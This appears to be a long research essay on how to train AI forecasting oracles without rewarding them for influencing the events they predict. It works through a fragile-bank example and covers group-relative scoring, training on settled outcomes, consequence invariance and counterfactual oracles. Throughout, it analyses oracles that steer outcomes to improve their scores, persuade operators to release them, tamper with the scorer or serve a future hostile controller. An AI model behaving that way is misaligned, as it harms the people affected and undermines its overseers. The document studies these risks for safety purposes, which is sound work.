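Trainers can also remove the incentive to skip questions. They could assign each skipped question a loss of 0.25, which is the Brier loss for answering 50%. No honest forecast has a higher expected loss, provided the answer doesn't affect the event. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a different approach, in which a tournament ranks people by the sum of their scores relative to other forecasters and counts a skipped question as zero. Anyone who expects to beat the others then has a reason to answer.

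A side effect of this is that an oracle that knows nothing about a question may score better by copying the average forecast than by leaving the question blank. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* shows that this is true of forecasters when their total relative Brier score counts. Copying would add no information, and it would make the existing forecast look better supported than it was. An oracle should also not publicly answer some questions, such as one about a bank so fragile that any published forecast might start a run. The operators should withhold those questions themselves, because they couldn't tell from the scores whether an oracle that declined to answer was being prudent or protecting its record.

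A third remedy is to compare scores only between answers to the same question. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, a forecaster's average lead over everyone else on a question, so the scores for each question add up to zero. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier loss on each question from every system's loss. ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. Honest forecasters with the same information then gain nothing by seeking out easy questions.

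An oracle scored against other forecasters can still gain by influencing the result. Suppose several others have given the fragile bank a 67% chance of failing, and can't change their forecasts. If the oracle also publishes 67%, it has no lead. If it announces that the bank is certain to fail, its expected loss is 0.05 and theirs is 0.13, which gives it a lead of 0.08. It does even better by announcing that the bank is perfectly safe. That cuts the chance of failure to 10%, so the oracle's expected loss is 0.10 while theirs rises to 0.41, a lead of 0.31. The oracle would do best by making the bank fail if it were scored only on its own loss, but scoring it against the others rewards it for making their forecasts wrong.

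An oracle competing with outsiders would therefore still choose the fragile bank over an event it couldn't influence. Trainers can remove that preference by comparing each of the oracle's answers only with its other answers to the same question, as GRPO does. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) likewise draws several forecasts of each past event from one model. Once trainers subtract the group's average, the scores add up to zero for every question, so the update gives no credit for choosing that question.

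This works only if every answer in the group is about the same event. If the question is which of fifty banks is most likely to fail, each answer may name a different bank, and the model again learns to pick the banks it can influence. Even when all the answers are about one bank, the published answer keeps the advantage described earlier, because only that answer can affect the result.

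## Training only on outcomes that are already fixed

An oracle can't influence a bank failure that has already happened. If trainers score it only on questions whose results were already recorded when it answered, it can't raise its reward during training by changing the world. Both the event and the record of its result must come before the answer. If the bank failed in 2023 through a forced merger, but the resolver was still deciding whether that counts when the oracle answered, the answer could in principle affect the decision.

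In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generated every question and looked up every outcome before training began. A program used news articles available up to a certain date to write a yes/no question about what might happen days or weeks later. For each of the 5,120 training questions, the model wrote four chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The trainers graded the four probabilities with the log score and compared them with one another, as GRPO does.

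On 293 questions from Metaculus, training lowered the average Brier loss from 0.247, hardly better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. An untrained model from the same family, about seven times as large, scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model lowered its loss only to 0.239. On 500 computer-generated questions like those used in training, the loss fell less, from 0.243 to 0.198. So for questions that resolve within weeks, trainers can get a much better forecaster without letting its answers affect the results.

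### Keeping the result from the model

Fixed outcomes bring a different problem, because the result may appear in the model's original training text or in a document it reads. Turtel and colleagues therefore used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training text ends. They also left out articles with missing or unclear dates.

Hiding the outcome from the model is harder when the model does its own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches the web, reads pages and fetches financial data before it forecasts. Their 2,113 training questions came from Polymarket and had resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. Three filters limit what the model can see. One blocks certain sites, including prediction markets, another removes material dated after the forecast, and the third uses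 a language model to check whether each remaining page gives the result away.

The filters can also remove useful evidence. One question asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filters rejected two pages that the model tried to open, and in its first five steps it found little more recent than the 2024 election campaign. It answered 20% and scored well because the question resolved "no", but research about 2026 contributed little to that score.

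After training, the model's average loss on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both would have done slightly better by answering 50% to every question. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues kept only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%, but the market prices scored 0.189. Training helped more with calibration, reducing the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 0.185 to 0.128.

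The share of questions the model answered also rose, from 79% to nearly 100%. Giving no answer earned a reward of 0.55, while a forecast of 50% earned 0.75 whatever the outcome, so the model had no reason to skip hard questions.

Good evidence seems to matter a lot in this kind of training. Afifi and colleagues describe earlier work by Jeen and colleagues, who trained a larger model on about 10,000 past questions. Its test score rose by seven points when the prompts included research notes, but by only three when they didn't. A filter that removes too much evidence may therefore lower the score by about as much as training raises it.

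### Why the past runs out at long range

A past question can cover at most the time between the model's knowledge cutoff and today. The result has to be known by now, and the forecast can't start before the cutoff, because the model's training data would already include some of what came next. The forecast dates in *Future-as-Label* span seven months, and the longest wait in Afifi and colleagues' training set was 90 days.

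To train on five-year questions in December 2026, developers would need a model whose knowledge ends by December 2021. They could train a new one only on older text, but this would be expensive, and they would have to bring the model up to date before asking it about 2031. The model would also learn less from thousands of forecasts for 2021 to 2026 than from the same number of independent ones, because they would all depend on the same interest rates, elections and wars. Developers will probably train on short-range questions instead and hope that the skill carries over to long-range ones.

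The other limit applies over any time horizon. Hudson and Treutlein pointed out that an honest oracle and one that picks whichever answer will score best earn the same reward on historical data. That data also includes many forecasts that changed events, such as warnings that started bank runs. A model can learn from them how forecasts influence outcomes, even though training never rewards it for influencing them.

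*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls ordinary language-model training "consequence-blind", because the model's actions have no effect on the text it learns from. This stops being true when the text includes the output of AI models. A news archive from 2030 might quote the oracle's forecasts from 2026 and report how depositors responded to them. Turtel and colleagues say they are already exploring feedback from deployed forecasters.

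### Live questions

Live training prevents leaks because the results don't exist yet. Han and colleagues also wanted their model to learn what to search for while the news was still developing. However, they can use only the results they can collect the next evening. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable result, because a source was late or the event was postponed or cancelled. At that rate, eight days of training with 500 questions a day would yield about 2,600 scored questions.

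The system drops a question after one failed attempt to find the result, even if the result appears a day later. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful feedback and leave longer waits for future work. They also describe Echo, another live system from the company UniPat AI, which scores the forecaster's reasoning against set criteria and rewards it accordingly. This gives the model no reward for influencing the result, but it again risks rewarding polish.

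Han and colleagues don't describe publishing their model's forecasts, but a company running a similar system would probably want to sell them, and its customers could then affect the outcomes it forecasts.

### When the company publishes one of several answers

Suppose the company samples four answers to each question, as Han and colleagues do, then publishes one at random and scores all four against the same outcome. Write p₁ for the published answer and q(p₁) for the chance that the bank fails after depositors have read it. The expected Brier loss of any answer pᵢ in the group is

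(pᵢ − q(p₁))² + q(p₁)(1 − q(p₁)).

The second term is the same for all four answers, so subtracting the group's average removes it. An answer therefore gains only by being closer than the others to the chance of failure that the published answer produced.

The table shows this for the fragile bank with c = 0.1 and s = 0.85, whose accurate forecast is 67%. The four sampled answers are 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Each row gives every answer's expected advantage (its score minus the group's average) when the company publishes the answer on the left.

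| Published answer | Chance of failure | Advantage of 40% | Advantage of 60% | Advantage of 70% | Advantage of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | +0.075 | +0.051 | +0.009 | −0.135 |
| 60% | 61% | −0.010 | +0.034 | +0.026 | −0.050 |
| 70% | 69.5% | −0.053 | +0.026 | +0.035 | −0.008 |
| 90% | 86.5% | −0.138 | +0.009 | +0.052 | +0.078 |
| Average | | −0.031 | +0.030 | +0.030 | −0.029 |

The published answer does best in every row, because publishing an answer moves the outcome towards it. But the 90% answer loses whenever the company publishes one of the others, so on average the update favours 60% and 70%, the answers closest to the accurate one. If the trainers had sampled a single answer and compared its score with scores on other banks, 90% would have looked far better than 70%, because its expected loss is 0.12, against 0.21 for 70%.

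The same is true whenever the bank's response is linear and the sampled answers are spread symmetrically around their average, m. The average update is then proportional to q(m) − m, with no extra term for influence. Comparing answers within a group therefore makes policy gradients behave more like the error-correcting learner described earlier.

Small changes can remove this protection. For example, if the company used the other three answers only for comparison and updated the model on the published one alone, the lowest and highest answers would gain the most. In the table, 40% and 90% each gain about 0.08 when published, while 60% and 70% gain about 0.03.

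The choice of which answer to publish also matters. Suppose the company always publishes the most alarming of the four, which is typically five points above their average. Depositors then respond to that higher number, the failures raise the average, and the most alarming answer rises with it. If the spread of answers stays the same, the average settles at about 95%.

The comparison also has no effect when the company chooses between whole models. Han and colleagues saved a copy of their model after each day of training and tested all the copies on the same questions. If a company instead published each copy's forecasts for a month and kept the copy with the lowest loss, it would bring back the outer loop of selection described earlier.

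### A ban on rewarding consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule against favouring a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its deployed answers. The rule applies to the training objective, the weight updates and the choice between saved copies. LawZero, the research organisation where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, calls this property consequence invariance. The paper argues for the safety of LawZero's "Scientist AI" design.

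Scoring the oracle on banks that had already failed would satisfy this rule. Scoring its published 2026 answer in 2032 would break the rule, even with the group comparison. Grading the answer in 2026 on an expert's guess about its effects would also break it.

The predictor would learn from a fixed set of records. It would start with a prior that spreads belief over many possible causal explanations of the world, favouring simple ones, and then adjust those beliefs to fit the records. The result is called the Bayesian posterior, and the training loss is zero only if every answer matches it. An exact match isn't achievable in practice, so the aim is to get close.

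Most records would describe what people said, with the source and date attached. "The bank's chief executive said in 2026 that it was sound" is true even if the bank was about to collapse. To explain such a record, the predictor has to estimate whether the bank was sound. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will stop the predictor from imitating the aims of the people who wrote its training text. For similar reasons, it would start from random weights instead of an existing language model. The forecasters described above would therefore not qualify, even those whose rewards satisfy the ban.

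The paper also gives a mathematical version of the rule. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and share the same past, swapping their labels should not change how training treats a predictor. One example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. A predictor that satisfies the rule can't steer the number to +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 must have a mirror image towards −10. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

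A bank's survival and failure are rarely equally likely, so trainers can't simply swap them. The rule would have to rely on finer symmetries among the chance events that determine whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express, but they don't analyse this. They also leave open exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain-language ban.

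### Forecasts as actions

A predictor trained this way should still account for the effect of its forecasts on people. In ordinary records, a published forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing is mostly a sign that the bank is in trouble. Anyone who wants to know the effect of the forecast itself has to separate the harm it causes from the harm from the bank's existing problems.

Bengio and colleagues do this by treating publication as an intervention. They ask the predictor how likely the bank is to fail if somebody sets the published number to q, whatever the evidence says. This can change its beliefs about what depositors will do next, but not about the bank's past accounts. A separate program then looks for a number that stays accurate once published:

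q = predicted chance of failure if the operators publish q.

The solutions are fixed points. There may be several, or if there are none, the program can choose the number that comes closest to being one. The program is ordinary code, and people can inspect its criteria, so the choice doesn't depend on anything hidden in the predictor's weights.

The choice of criteria can matter a great deal. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, 10%, 60% and 90% were all accurate. Bengio and colleagues would allow the program to prefer the fixed point with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 10%. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the least committal prediction about the future. On a natural reading, that would be 60%, the closest to even odds, and six times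 as many banks would fail as at 10%. Choosing the least harmful prediction seems clearly better for depositors, but it means the operators decide what happens to the bank.

The operators can also use a "guardrail", which withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Suppose the fragile bank has a 10% chance of failing if the oracle publishes nothing, and a 67% chance if it publishes a forecast of 67%. Publishing then raises the odds of failure from 1:9 to 2:1, an eighteenfold increase, or 2.9 in log-odds. Any reasonably strict limit would block the answer.

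The design depends on the predictor correctly estimating how people will react. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. The problem is serious for banks, because a slight difference in how nervous depositors are can move the accurate forecast by fifty points. The design also assumes that the causes of future events have already operated in the past. This is least likely to hold for the reaction that matters most here, because depositors have rarely read forecasts from an AI they trust. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but depositors with real savings may behave differently.

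### Does the next training run bring the incentive back?

The best evidence about how depositors react would come from forecasts that the operators had published. Bengio and colleagues don't let a training run use the consequences of its own predictor's answers, but they allow a later run to include them as ordinary observations in a larger set of records.

Whether this restores the incentive depends on how the trainers use the record. Suppose the record reads "the oracle published 90% in 2026, and the bank failed in 2028". If the trainers retrieve the stored answer in 2032 and make the model more likely to give it again, they are rewarding that answer for everything it did in between, even if they do this in a new training run. If they instead ask a new model about the old case and compare its answer with the result, the new answer can't have affected the bank, so the sum that measures influence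 in the earlier comparison of two answers is zero.

A predictor's forecasts can still affect the outcomes used to train its successor. Suppose the first predictor's published forecasts wrongly gave every fragile bank a 100% chance of failing, and 95% of them failed. If the training records omit those forecasts, the second predictor will learn to predict 95%. About 91% of the next group will then fail, and 87% of the group after that, so the error takes several generations of predictors to fade. If there are several fixed points, the error might never fade, because the forecasts could settle at 90% when 10% would have been equally accurate.

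Recording the forecasts that operators published helps, because the new predictor can then attribute some of the bank failures to those forecasts. But if the old predictor always gave fragile banks a 100% chance of failure, the new one can't learn from the records how depositors respond to lower forecasts, and few operators would want to experiment on banks.

Training an oracle on the records does not reward it for starting such a loop, for example by distorting its answers in 2026 to shape the training data of 2032. But if it had already acquired a goal of that kind in some other way, it could use its published answers to influence its successors.

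Choosing between trained versions by their results in deployment could still reward influence over outcomes. Bengio and colleagues' description of the design excludes using those results to select future predictors, so a company following it couldn't keep whichever version had the best record on published forecasts. A forecasting business would find this rule hard to follow, since its customers would want to see that record. The company could compare versions on settled questions instead, but this wouldn't show how a version behaves when people read its answers.

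### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

Removing the reward for influence doesn't guarantee a harmless predictor, since training might produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to bound that risk. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit compared with publishing nothing at all. At every stage of training,

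probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band before training, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the risk would be at most one in a million.

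The proof takes only a few lines because it just averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that C and R are small. For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not systematically favour dangerous predictors if it gets no signal about consequences. It could still favour them by accident, if they shared some feature that helps with accuracy.

The argument for R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to wrongly approve 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They give this figure only to convey the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

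Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that underestimated the harm of gradual persuasion would probably approve most of the 10,000 messages for the same reason. An oracle that didn't understand bank runs would misjudge thousands of banks at once. According to the paper's appendix, the bound weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

In practice, researchers can't calculate either number directly. Random networks almost never forecast well, so researchers can't draw a large sample of good ones and count the dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

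The bound also measures danger by what the ideal posterior would predict from the available records. If the records contain no sign that AI forecasts can start bank runs, a predictor that starts them may not count as dangerous. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, several predictors affecting one another, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The guardrail checks answers one at a time, and small effects may add up. A thousand forecasts that each raised the log-odds of a banking panic by 0.01 would each stay within a limit of 0.05, but if their effects added together, they would multiply the odds of a panic by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that even the ideal predictor would stay within the overall limit across all its answers.

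The paper reports no trained predictor, and it gives requirements for preparing the records but no finished method for doing so. Its case for safety is so far entirely theoretical, whereas Turtel and colleagues have a working forecaster but no comparable guarantee.

### Asking the predictor what to do

A predictor with no goals can still become part of a system that has them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin objected that a user could ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. A regulator might do this with a thousand ways of rescuing the bank. Bengio agreed this would work and said he plans to build agents in much the same way.

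He thinks the main danger is that a clever search for actions will find the questions the predictor gets wrong. This can happen even without deception. Suppose every rescue plan really has a 50% chance of working, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. The best-looking of a thousand plans will appear to have about a 66% chance, purely because of the predictor's error.

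Bengio answers that the predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, so the system could reject questions on which it was unreliable. That would help if the predictor could identify where it was unreliable. But for a rescue plan that nobody has tried, it would have to estimate its reliability from the same records that left it uncertain about the plan.

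## Hiding the answer until the question resolves

Training on settled outcomes doesn't work well for five-year questions, because too few of them have resolved since the model's knowledge cutoff. An open question about 2031 can still give a safe training signal if nobody reads the answer before the result comes in, but an oracle is useless if nobody reads any of its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution, which they call a counterfactual oracle, is to hide a small random share of the answers and train only on those.

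Suppose the operators hide 1% of answers. For the bank question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The operators ask for the probability that the bank will fail before the end of 2031, and the oracle answers.
2. A random number generator decides whether to hide the answer.
3. In 99 cases out of 100, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do the operators read the answer and publish it.
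4. In the remaining case, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, follows a data source that the operators named in advance, and computes the reward when the question resolves.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, earning it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer, but a counterfactual oracle would gain nothing from it because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer.

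### Why the best answer ignores its own effect

Write o for the oracle's answer, ε for the probability of an erasure, and q₀ for the chance that the bank fails if nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change ε, because the generator takes no account of the answer. It can't change q₀ either, because in an erasure the answer reaches nobody. If the reward is minus the Brier loss, the expected reward is

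−ε[(o − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)] + (1 − ε) × 0,

which is highest when o = q₀. The same argument works for any proper scoring rule.

An oracle whose answer stays hidden until the question resolves can't raise its score by lowering the uncertainty term, as it could if people read the answer earlier. In the earlier notation, s is zero for every answer that earns a reward. A learner that maximizes its score and one that corrects its error therefore both end up at q₀, so trainers can safely use policy gradients. The fragile bank has a 10% chance of failing if the oracle publishes nothing, so the oracle does best by answering 10% instead of announcing certain failure.

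The argument depends on the oracle being unable to predict or influence the draw. If it could tell which answers the operators would hide, it could be honest in those and say anything in the rest, and training would never correct it. An oracle penalised by its Brier loss would also prefer people to read its answers, because it receives zero for answers that are read and a penalty for those that are hidden. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a deceptive model couldn't manipulate a truly random generator.

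### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 0.7 times this baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast, so a company with a baseline of 6 and a forecast of 6 made 7.8. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased forecasts.

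The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Once it has learned every baseline, each published forecast is too low, because the actual profit is 1.3 times the forecast. If the questions cover all the companies equally, the average squared error on published forecasts stays at about 19.

For comparison, a published forecast o is accurate only if it equals the profit it produces, so o = 0.7b + 0.6o for a company with baseline b. This gives o = 1.75b, or 10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6. Users who know the formula can privately expect 7.8 when the oracle publishes 6. But if they publish 7.8 as a correction, the profit rises to 8.88, and further corrections approach 10.5.

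The experiment illustrates the derivation but hardly tests it. The profits aren't random, so the network only has to memorise 26 numbers, and the results arrive immediately. Armstrong and O'Rourke also plot the error against the number of erased forecasts, which leaves out the forecasts that weren't erased. With 1% erasure, there are about 99 of those for every erased one, and the network learns nothing from them.

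### What a five-year wait does to the method

The system has to store an erased answer from 2026 until the bank fails or 2031 ends, and the trainers can't use its score before then, so the incentivized episode is still five years long. Hiding the answer stops it from affecting the bank, but the reward still depends on everything else that happens to the bank in those years, including the effects of the oracle's other answers.

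This doesn't matter to the kind of oracle Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, which cares only about its present answer. But erasure doesn't restrain an oracle that wants a good total score. In the earlier example, such an oracle gave up 0.01 on a new question about a banking panic to gain 0.02 on five open questions. With 1% erasure, each question is equally unlikely to count, so the oracle expects to lose 0.0001 and gain just under 0.0002, and the trade is still worthwhile. Hudson and Treutlein similarly warn that a counterfactual oracle might distort its predictions to get a stream of questions it prefers.

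The method also produces very little data. If the operators ask 1,000 five-year questions a year and hide 1% of the answers, they get ten labels a year. Apart from the occasional early failure, the first labels arrive five years after the questions are asked. By the rough test used earlier, a learner needs about 580 scored questions to tell a 5% forecast from a correct forecast of 10%.

| Share of answers hidden | Labels a year | Years until 580 labels have arrived |
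|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 63 |
| 10% | 100 | 11 |
| 50% | 500 | 6 |

Hiding more answers speeds up training, but it leaves more customers without a forecast. Some of the hidden answers will be warnings. If the oracle gives a bank a 90% chance of failing and the generator hides the answer, the operators cannot warn its depositors.

The model can learn most of its forecasting from past events, so the erased questions don't have to supply all of its training. Even a few labels can reveal gross distortion. If an oracle predicted that ten fragile banks were certain to fail and the operators hid all ten answers, about nine of the banks would survive, showing that the predictions were badly wrong.

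### The same method without the thought experiment

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) shows that the design is a form of supervised learning, in which "erasing" an answer means choosing that question as a training example. The model doesn't have to reason about imaginary worlds, because it trains on real cases in which nobody saw its answer. People may look at the question while they establish the result, but not at the model's answer. Armstrong likewise concluded that the design doesn't need a reward function and would work with a model that only predicts the next item in a sequence.

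In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason to choose the training examples at random after the model has answered. If the model can't predict which examples will be chosen, the questions it trains on can't differ noticeably from the ones it answers for users, so good behaviour on the first must carry over to the second. Christiano thinks most systems need less protection than this.

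With five-year questions, the guarantee covers answers the model gave years ago rather than its current ones. The labels that arrive in 2032 show how well the model answered in 2026, but by then it is answering questions about 2037. If a change in banking law in 2029 made bank runs less likely, the labels would reflect it only gradually. Dai warns that a model may perform badly, possibly harmfully, while it adjusts to new conditions. A model trained on five-year questions would always be adjusting to conditions several years old.

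### Incentive without ability

Everitt and colleagues analyse the design with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from there to the reward. The system therefore can influence the world and has an incentive to do so.

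The counterfactual oracle never has both an incentive to influence the outcome and a way to do so. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the outcome. When the machine scores the answer, the incentive remains, but the answer has no effect on the world.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the oracle's objective in a single diagram containing two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy but not in the other, and only the unread copy affects the reward, so the oracle in the diagram has no incentive to influence the real world. In the actual training procedure, however, an oracle whose answer is erased still stands to gain if the bank's fate changes. The procedure's safety therefore depends on the erased answer having no effect on the bank for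 five years, and there are several ways it could come to have one.

### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke tell operators not to put an erased question to a second oracle. If they do, the first oracle's best answer becomes the chance of failure when people may have read the second oracle's forecast, instead of the chance when nobody has a forecast. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to be tempted, because they want answers to all their questions and could easily ask again in different words. Over five years this would be hard to avoid, because some customer is bound to ask about the same bank in 2027, or about its largest lender.

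Suppose the operators keep asking about the fragile bank until they get an answer they are allowed to read. The depositors then always read an answer from the model, even when the scored answer is hidden. If the model answers p every time, the bank's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.85p, so the model settles at 67%. The operators have accidentally recreated the earlier method of publishing one answer and training on another, which leads to a fixed point.

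Occasional lapses do less damage. If the operators ask again after a share r of erasures, the model settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.85r), which is 17% if they ask again half the time and 43% if they ask again 90% of the time.

The trainers could discard every erased question that somebody asked again, but people are most likely to ask again about banks in trouble, so the remaining examples would make banks look too safe. Hiding answers bank by bank might work better. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure and reward the oracle with the sum of the scores. The operators could choose 1% of banks at random and hide every answer about them until 2031, but answers about the banking system as a whole would still be public. A model that could search the web might also notice that a bank had no public forecast and work out that its answer would be hidden, which would undo Christiano's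 guarantee.

### When several companies have oracles

Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer but everybody reads the other oracle's. The two predictions are consistent with each other only at a fixed point.

The same thing happens with the fragile bank if depositors react to whichever forecast they can see. Each oracle's best answer is 0.1 plus 0.85 times the other's answer, so both settle at 67%. Hiding one forecast therefore makes little difference if newspapers print a matching one.

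If both companies hide 1% of their answers independently, they will hide the same one only once in 10,000 questions. At 1,000 questions a year, that is one usable label every ten years. The companies could restore the rate to ten a year by sharing a random number generator, so that they always hide forecasts for the same banks. But a third company that didn't join them could spoil the training data for both.

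Hubinger and colleagues would prefer the model to predict a world that contains no other powerful AI systems. Trainers can't collect examples from such a world, and Hudson and Treutlein add that it might be too different from ours to be informative. If only the oracle itself were missing, people would probably build another. Hudson and Treutlein suggest instead imagining it replaced by a much simpler oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities.

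Whenever operators hid an answer, they could publish the historical failure rate for similar banks in its place, which would give customers less reason to look elsewhere for a forecast. If that rate were 10%, the fragile bank's chance of failing would be 18.5%, and the oracle would learn to answer 18.5%. The published rate would still influence depositors, but the oracle would not control it.

### Can the trainers trust the scorer?

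The design assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the system that scores hidden answers. In a comment on Dai's post, Alex Turner called this a large assumption, because the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He argued that trying to make the scorer very hard to hack has the same weakness as confining an AI to a box, because people are still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them. Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the scorer only stores a number and later measures its distance from an independently recorded result.

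Christiano replied that gradient training wouldn't optimise for hacking the scorer, although a model that managed it would stop receiving corrections. He thought the real problem was what goal the model had acquired. Dai agreed that this was the harder question. A model that wants its answer to be close to the result behaves just like one that wants the machine to record a low loss, until it gets a chance to tamper with the machine. Even the first model might try to change the result to match its answer. Dai concluded that trainers need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that minimises its error while ignoring any influence it has on the result.

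Dai and Evan Hubinger also disagreed about whether such an oracle would stay myopic. Dai expected gradient training to remove any concern for later questions, because that concern raises the loss on the present one. Hubinger thought simple agents might naturally care about what happens after an episode ends, especially if their actions in one episode can affect the next. Dai's argument seems stronger for an oracle that gives a single number and learns only from its error. But if the trainers start from a language model that already has longer-term goals, ten labels a year may be too few to remove them.

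Dai suggests another danger of long waits, which is that the oracle might predict that a hostile AI or government will control its training signal by the time the question resolves. This is much more plausible over five years than over five days. The oracle's best answer would then be whatever the new controller will mark as correct, which might be something that would help the controller if people read it. But the controller would have to take the trouble to reward an answer that nobody had read, even though it would benefit only if the answer had been published.

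### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Even when hiding the answer works as intended, the published answer describes a situation that no longer exists. The oracle gives the fragile bank a 10% chance of failing, depositors read this, and the chance rises to 18.5%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this objection to counterfactual questions in general. People who ask a question know that they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes they won't "describes the wrong world". The paper prefers predictions that are still accurate after someone reads them, and looks for a way to handle questions with several such predictions.

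The error is likely to grow as the wait gets longer. In the earlier example, reactions to a forecast built up from s = 0.1 to s = 0.5. If a bank has a 10% chance of failing without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 10% would raise that chance to 11% at first and eventually to 15%.

In the fragile bank's case, however, the inaccurate forecast does much less harm than the accurate one.

| What the operators publish | Stated chance of failure | Actual chance of failure |
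|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 10% |
| The counterfactual oracle's answer | 10% | 18.5% |
| The accurate answer | 67% | 67% |
| The answer with the best score when people read it | 100% | 95% |

For some purposes, the world without the forecast is also the right one to ask about. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acts on them. A regulator needs to know what will happen to the bank if nobody warns it, while a depositor deciding whether to move her savings needs to know how likely the bank is to fail now that everyone has read the forecast. If the operators publish the oracle's number, they should say which of these questions it answers.

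Questions about possible actions are more demanding. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the generator hides the answer. Similarly, a regulator who asked whether a certain rescue would save a bank would have to attempt the rescue without knowing the oracle's answer whenever the generator hid it.

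### Erasing the answer only in the oracle's model

Holtman moves the erasure from the real world into the oracle's model of it. The system first learns a model of how the world works. It then picks the answer that best predicts what would happen next if people saw a blank screen. In reality, people always see the answer. The operators therefore don't have to hide any forecasts, and the oracle gets no reward for what its published answers cause. Hubinger and colleagues have a similar idea for a predictive model. They would ask it to assume that everyone has been told, based on a random number, to ignore its output.

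The oracle can't easily learn what people do when they see a blank screen, because they never see one. Holtman notes that occasional real erasures would supply examples, but these would bring back the five-year wait. A more sophisticated learner could use occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little about the bank as a blank screen. But if the oracle already publishes forecasts for nearly every bank, it will have few recent records of depositors who hadn't read a forecast.

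Nobody can check a prediction about a world that never existed. Hudson and Treutlein worry that training might therefore favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones. Predicting an imaginary world also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the real one. They compare this to asking a person whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, since the person might choose an answer to impress friends.

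### Limiting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer and rewards each one on its outcome. For protection, it limits the oracle to a short list of answers, none of which could plausibly lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The operators could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

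For the bank, the operators might permit 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Rounding an unread forecast to the nearest of these eleven values adds at most 0.0025 to its expected Brier loss. The oracle can no longer write a persuasive message, but it can still start a run, because 100% is permitted and still scores best for the fragile bank. If the operators remove everything above 20%, the best-scoring answer becomes 0%, which would falsely reassure depositors.

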